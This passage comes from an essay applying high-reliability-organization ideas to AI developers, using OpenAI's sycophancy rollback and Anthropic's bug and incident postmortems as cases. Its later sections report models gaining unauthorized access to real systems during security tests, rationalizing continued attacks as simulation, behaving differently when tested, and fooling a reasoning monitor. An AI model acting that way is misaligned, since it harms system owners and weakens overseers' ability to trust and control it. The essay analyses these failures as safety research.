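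The Singapore experiment comes closer, because its exercises made teams look for rival explanations and did little else. But it measured awareness and plans rather than accidents, and the teams used several exercises in the same session. The experiment suggests that a group can recover rival explanations, and the hospital studies suggest that broad programs may reduce harm, but no study connects the two.

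A narrow practice is easier to test than a broad principle. The AHRQ panel that declined to rate the HRO principles also considered I-PASS, a fixed sequence of topics that doctors cover when they hand a patient over to a colleague. Ten studies, two of them randomized trials, gave moderately certain evidence that I-PASS reduces errors and harm. Hospitals could test reluctance to simplify in a similar way by asking a randomly chosen half of their investigation teams to write down a second explanation, and the evidence that would distinguish it from the first, before closing a case. They could then compare how often the same kind of incident recurred after each group's investigations.

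Weick and Sutcliffe could object that the principles work only together, since people who fear punishment will not offer a second explanation. A trial of one principle might then show no effect even if the theory is right. This objection is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, and it would not apply to a trial in hospitals that already followed the other four principles.

### The critics' case and the replies

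The Berkeley researchers picked organizations with good records and looked for what they had in common. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, object that this method cannot show whether the shared practices caused the success. Organizations with many accidents might have the same habits, and the original studies included none for comparison.

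The researchers can fairly reply that they were trying to find out how these organizations worked, and that successful cases are a sensible place to look for ideas. The hospital studies were a chance to test those ideas on organizations that had not yet succeeded. But many of the hospitals were already performing well when the studies began, so the studies partly repeated the original problem of looking only at successful organizations.

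Leveson and colleagues also argue that the original organizations had unusual advantages. La Porte and Paula Consolini, who studied these organizations, wrote that the people in them "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". Aircraft carriers had seen only a few major changes in about 75 years. In peacetime, a carrier could delay flights in bad weather without serious consequences. Most companies work with less certainty and have more to lose by waiting.

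This objection applies strongly to reluctance to simplify. People who understand a technology well can usually find a test that separates two explanations, but when nobody understands it, the list of explanations may keep growing. The principle is also easier to follow if an organization can stop safely while it investigates. A sailor who halts a landing makes the ship safer, but a pilot who abandons a landing at a busy airport may fly into the path of another aircraft. Leveson and colleagues report recent near misses of this kind.

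HRO researchers have a partial answer to the charge that the work they studied was simple. La Porte and Consolini write that people in these organizations "fear being lulled" into thinking they have prepared for everything. A carrier's equipment may change slowly, but its crew and the weather change faster, so people still have to adjust to things that no procedure covers. This doesn't show that the same habits are enough when the technology itself is new.

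Another objection is that a system can be reliable without being safe, or the reverse. Leveson and colleagues define reliability as the probability that a part does what its designers specified, and safety as freedom from unacceptable losses. When the Mars Polar Lander lowered its legs during descent, they produced a brief false signal, as engineers expected. Following its specification, the software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines. The lander crashed although every part had worked as specified.

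HRO researchers use "reliability" more loosely, to include the avoidance of serious accidents, so the two sides disagree partly about what the word means. The lander is still a hard case for them, because preoccupation with failure helps little when nothing has failed. Reluctance to simplify might have helped at the design stage, if someone had asked what else the signal could mean. The false signal was known, but the designers had not connected it with the software that controlled the engines.

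Perrow's objection, that good habits cannot remove the dangers of complex and tightly coupled systems, is harder to settle. HRO researchers answered that air traffic control and aircraft carriers were complex and tightly coupled but had very few accidents. Leveson and colleagues reject both arguments. They point out that air traffic control is loosely coupled on purpose, with separate sectors and enough space between aircraft for controllers to correct mistakes. Its safety is therefore partly due to its design and does not show that habits can overcome tight coupling. But Perrow's theory also fits the accident record poorly. Perrow classed nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, yet commercial aircraft rarely crash and no nuclear weapon had ever detonated by accident. Perrow admitted that he might have inferred some of the classifications from the accident rates they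 were supposed to explain.

The political scientist Scott Sagan sided with Perrow after documenting near misses with American nuclear weapons. He argued that backup systems can add complexity and so create new ways to fail. Leveson and colleagues observe that the near misses fit either theory, since they may show that the weapons were well protected or that the United States was lucky.

Sagan also argues that groups inside an organization have their own interests and may hide a failure or defend a convenient explanation to avoid blame. Pressure can also come from an organization's leaders. Before Columbia was lost, NASA gave shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down the seconds to the deadline for completing the International Space Station. *Revisiting high-reliability organizing* (Ford, 2018) adds that people's sense of identity can encourage simple interpretations, which suggests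 that some may hold on to an explanation even when they have nothing to gain from it.

Weick and Sutcliffe propose changing the incentives by rewarding people who admit mistakes. The hospital studies suggest this is possible but difficult. At the first 18 VA facilities, scores for openness about errors rose faster than elsewhere, but scores for trust did not.

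## Applying the principle to frontier AI developers

Some proposals for applying HRO ideas to AI concern organizations that use AI, such as a police force with face recognition software. Others concern frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The difference matters because a police force can study a fairly stable product, while a developer keeps changing its product and is often the first to see how it fails.

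### From users of AI to its developers

*Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) argues that where errors could be catastrophic, people and AI together must function as an HRO, and that organizations that cannot meet this standard should not use the technology. Its example is the South Wales Police, who used face recognition at 15 public events. They caught 234 people with outstanding warrants and had 2,451 false alarms, so about 91 percent of the alarms were wrong. Dietterich thought the force could cope because someone can check each alarm before acting on it. But an officer whose body camera raises a false alarm during an armed confrontation has no time to consider a second explanation.

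Dietterich also wanted AI systems themselves to follow the principles, for example by combining several different models so that an error in one would not decide the outcome. This resembles considering several interpretations at once, but models trained on similar data may make the same mistake.

In *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* (2022), a set of notes from about ten hours of reading, LessWrong writer Raymond Arnold asked what AI developers could learn from high-reliability organizations. Arnold guessed that the advice to avoid oversimplifying and to track failures would transfer to AI research, while the advice to focus on operations rather than strategy seemed better suited to tactical work. Arnold also suspected that AI research was more like designing new aircraft for a carrier than running its flight deck, but did not know where to find studies of such design work. In 2023,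 Arnold used one hospital system's nine-year program as a rough lower bound on how long it takes to change an organization's culture in this way.

The same year, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, listed organizational failures as one of four main sources of AI catastrophe and recommended a stronger safety culture. These early proposals explained why developers should care about the principles but said little about what a researcher should do differently day to day.

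### A code for safety claims

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) makes a more detailed proposal. Alignment research tries to make AI systems act according to human values. Navaie points out that most AI research has to show what a system can do, whereas safety research has to show what it will not do, even when someone tries to provoke it. No finite set of tests can prove that. A clean result therefore has at least two explanations: the system is safe, or the tests missed a failure.

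Navaie proposes a code of eight principles, three of which apply reluctance to simplify fairly directly. Independent verification means a separate team tries to refute any major safety claim. Institutionalized skepticism makes hostile review the default, and the critics publish their report alongside the paper. "Epistemic hygiene" includes devil's advocates, audits by people from other disciplines, and clear labels on conjecture.

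Epistemic hygiene is the closest of these to Weick and Sutcliffe's idea, but it largely disappears when Navaie turns the code into a scoring system. The eighth principle becomes "decision relevance", and a paper can earn full marks on it even if nobody argued for a different explanation. The principle on uncertainty partly makes up for this by calling for researchers to list their assumptions and state what evidence would show they were wrong.

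People have more duties when the stakes are higher. Those doing exploratory work mainly have to label their conjectures, keep a simple list of uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest, but a claim that a company uses to justify releasing a model must normally satisfy all eight principles.

In a pilot study, Navaie also checked ten published alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations in some depth, but none of the ten cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its central claim.

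The sample is very small, and Navaie coded it alone. The 95 percent confidence interval for independent verification is 0 to 27.8 percent. This fits Navaie's conclusion that the practice is not common, but it may not be rare either. The count may also miss some checks, because a paper cannot cite a replication that appeared after it. A larger study, with at least 30 papers and a second coder, is in progress.

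The code covers claims that researchers write down. Many anomalies inside a company never become a claim in a paper, so someone there should have the job of questioning the accepted explanation. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) recommends senior posts for safety staff and incentives for "curmudgeons", defined as "pathologically critical thinkers". (AUC is a common score for how well a model performs.) The paper argues that good scores for a component can hide the risks of the whole system.

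One of their examples is a model that American health providers used to decide which patients needed extra care. It treated past spending as a measure of how ill a patient was. Black patients spent less than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, even though its developers had worried about bias. A curmudgeon might have asked whether patients could have low spending for reasons other than good health.

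Kroll and colleagues reject the idea that AI is an existential risk, while Navaie cites that risk as a reason for the code. Both support organized skepticism, which suggests that a company can appoint someone to question its safety claims without first settling that disagreement.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company finished the rollout on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

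OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed review. The automated evaluations generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares the results, those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, had said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with positive test results because of a few subjective impressions. It released the update and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

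The good numbers could have meant either that the model helped users or that it agreed with them, since a thumbs-up looks the same in both cases. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, and OpenAI used similar ratings among the measures in its A/B tests. The tests were therefore ill-suited to showing that the ratings were misleading. The testers' unease was weaker evidence, but it did not come from user ratings.

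OpenAI does not mention reluctance to simplify, so any claim about what the principle would have changed is an inference. Managers applying it would probably have asked what the testers had noticed, and what besides a better model could produce the same ratings, rather than trusting the testers over the users. Someone could then have described a quarrel to the model from each side in turn and checked whether it agreed with both. That would have taken little effort compared with dealing with a failed release. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and were researching related problems, such as emotional reliance.

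This looks easier in hindsight than it was. OpenAI does not report how often testers feel uneasy about an update that turns out to be fine. If this happens often, a rule that unease blocks a release would hold up many harmless updates, and managers would soon find ways around it. OpenAI has promised to block releases based on such impressions even when the metrics look good. This gives testers more influence, but it would work better if OpenAI also had to find out what the testers were reacting to.

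OpenAI's explanation of the failure also grew more complicated. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post, quotes the company's April 29 statement that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Three days later, OpenAI described several changes involving user feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. It believed that together they had weakened the main training signal that kept sycophancy in check. Someone who accepted the first explanation might have fixed the feedback signal and kept testing changes one at a time.

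### Anthropic's three overlapping bugs

OpenAI had one symptom to explain, but a few months later Anthropic faced several that did not seem connected. According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), three unrelated bugs made its Claude models worse between August and early September 2025.

The first bug, on August 5, sent about 0.8 percent of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made this much more common, affecting 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. A user's follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so one person could have repeated trouble while another had none. In late August, a second bug put Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers. A third bug, in the software that translates programs into instructions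 for Google's chips, sometimes discarded the most likely next word, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Anthropic called the result a "confusing mix of reports", as quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). At first the reports looked like normal variation. Anthropic's evaluations did not show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Complaints jumped on August 29, but nobody immediately connected them with the routine traffic change. On September 9 the company's status log, *Model output quality* (2025), listed two bugs, and the postmortem eight days later described three.

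Normal variation was a sensible first explanation for the reports, since some users are always dissatisfied. Engineers who were reluctant to simplify would also have considered that there might be several faults at once. If so, the reports should cluster by model, hardware and date, and each cluster should begin soon after a change to the system. Engineers who sorted the reports this way would probably have found the routing bug sooner, though this too is an inference. The third bug would still have been hard to find, because it came and went with unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were switched on. Considering more explanations also does not give engineers access to conversations they are not allowed to read.

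The principle applies more clearly to a decision engineers made before the third bug appeared. In December 2024 they had added a workaround for a fault that occasionally dropped words. They removed it in August because they believed they had fixed the cause, but the workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault. Before the removal, the absence of symptoms could have meant either that the fix had worked or that the workaround was still hiding a fault. Removing the workaround for a small share of traffic first might have shown which was true.

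Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, traced complaints about the company's coding tool to three separate changes. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that made Claude forget why it had made earlier choices, and told the model to write shorter answers. Engineers began investigating in early March, before two of these changes had happened, so an explanation that was complete then would have been incomplete by April.

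Weeks of testing had found no problem with the instruction to be brief. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the model's instructions to see what each one did, using a broader set of evaluations, and one evaluation showed a 3 percent drop. This approach is close to what Weick and Sutcliffe recommend, because it tests possible causes separately instead of checking whether the whole product seems normal. However, the engineers ran these tests after customers had complained. Anthropic had promised more sensitive evaluations in 2025, after an earlier complicated failure, but what it learned then evidently did not prevent this one.

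### Objections specific to AI

Arnold's main reason for doubt is that power plants, carriers and hospitals find out quickly when they have made a mistake, while AI researchers often do not. This is true of only some AI failures. OpenAI learned of its mistake from users within days, but developers might get no such warning about a model that behaves well until it has more power or freedom. Developers also lack the deep technical understanding that Leveson and colleagues argued the original HROs relied on.

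Slow feedback makes it harder to learn from outcomes, but a second explanation is most useful when feedback is slow, because researchers can infer little from the absence of accidents. They have to design a test instead of waiting for events to provide one. If they cannot think of a test, the principle gives them little more than a reason to be less confident.

Arnold doubted a hospital system's report that it had eliminated serious safety events. The definition of these events depended on a "deviation from the standard of care", which is vague, and the system had no formal process for training physicians to report problems. The doubt is reasonable, and reviews of hospital programs give little reason to rely on the figure. But the case for trying the principle at an AI company does not depend on eliminating serious failures, because even a modest reduction would be worth having.

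AI companies have the same difficulty counting incidents. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 records of its Claude models' work, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which the models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic (2026) later explained that the search had missed some records, and a fourth incident turned up in August. The company then scanned roughly 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious. A developer that reports no incidents should therefore also report which records it searched.

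**Competition and start-up norms.** Many AI companies grew out of a start-up culture that rewards speed, and a company that stops to investigate may lose ground to competitors. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing, under business pressure, told regulators that a flight-control subsystem was safe on the 737 MAX because it had worked on a military tanker. The pressure gave Boeing a strong reason not to question this convenient simplification, but the two aircraft differed in important ways, and fatal accidents followed.

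Some of the practices take so little time or money that companies can keep them up under competition. Writing down an alternative explanation takes minutes, and a gradual release that engineers can reverse costs less than a public failure. But a company will be most reluctant to delay a release when a competitor is about to launch, and no internal habit removes that incentive. For this reason, Navaie treats adoption as a coordination problem and wants funders and journals, as well as laboratories, to apply the code. Rules that bind every developer would help more than a promise by a single company.

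Haste can also distort safety work. Anthropic first described its July incidents as closer to operational failures, and reported that Claude appeared to have attacked real systems believing they were simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation as too strong, and partly blamed its wish to disclose the incidents quickly. Quick disclosure was still valuable, but Anthropic could have kept most of that value by publishing the first explanation as provisional, alongside the main alternative.

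The relevant experts may be harder to identify at an AI lab than on a carrier, where people usually know who understands the arresting cables. Arnold worries that the people best at designing AI may not be good at thinking about how it could go wrong. A lab that defers to expertise could then rely on the wrong expert, as NASA did when it relied on a tile specialist's view of a carbon panel. OpenAI's testers were experienced model designers, and even they did not name the problem they had sensed.

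Reluctance to simplify reduces this difficulty because managers do not have to choose one expert. They can ask people with different training to explain the evidence, then look for a test that distinguishes between their explanations. Managers still have to decide whose doubts to test, and someone who objects to every release does not help them decide. Companies would therefore benefit from recording which objections turned out to be right.

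An AI model may behave differently when it is being tested, whereas a reactor does not change its behavior because an inspector is present. Navaie notes that high-reliability engineering largely does not face this problem, and that a passed test may itself be a sign of deception. The obvious explanation of a model's motives can also be wrong. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined OpenAI agents that joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. According to its co-author Greenblatt (2026), the most common motive the agents gave in their reasoning was to learn how their test was scored, not to steal the answers.

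Anthropic's revised account of its incidents shows how investigators can check a model's explanation. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model's behavior changed little, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If the model had sincerely believed it was in a simulation, its behavior would be expected to change more. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. An automated monitor that read the model's reasoning would have missed the incident because it accepted that reasoning, though some of Anthropic's other monitors did catch the behavior. This is a reason for caution about Dietterich's hope that AI could watch for overconfidence, since a monitor adds little variety if it gets its account of events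 from the system it is supposed to check.

Still, tests of this kind may not show how models would behave in the real world. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. The newer models did so only after stating that they were in a simulation, which this time was true. In the real world, they might be more careful, or they might wrongly conclude that they were in a simulation.

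A developer that cannot tell whether a model was mistaken or reckless can still choose precautions that work in either case. One such precaution is cutting test systems off from the internet. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test systems had been cut off as intended.
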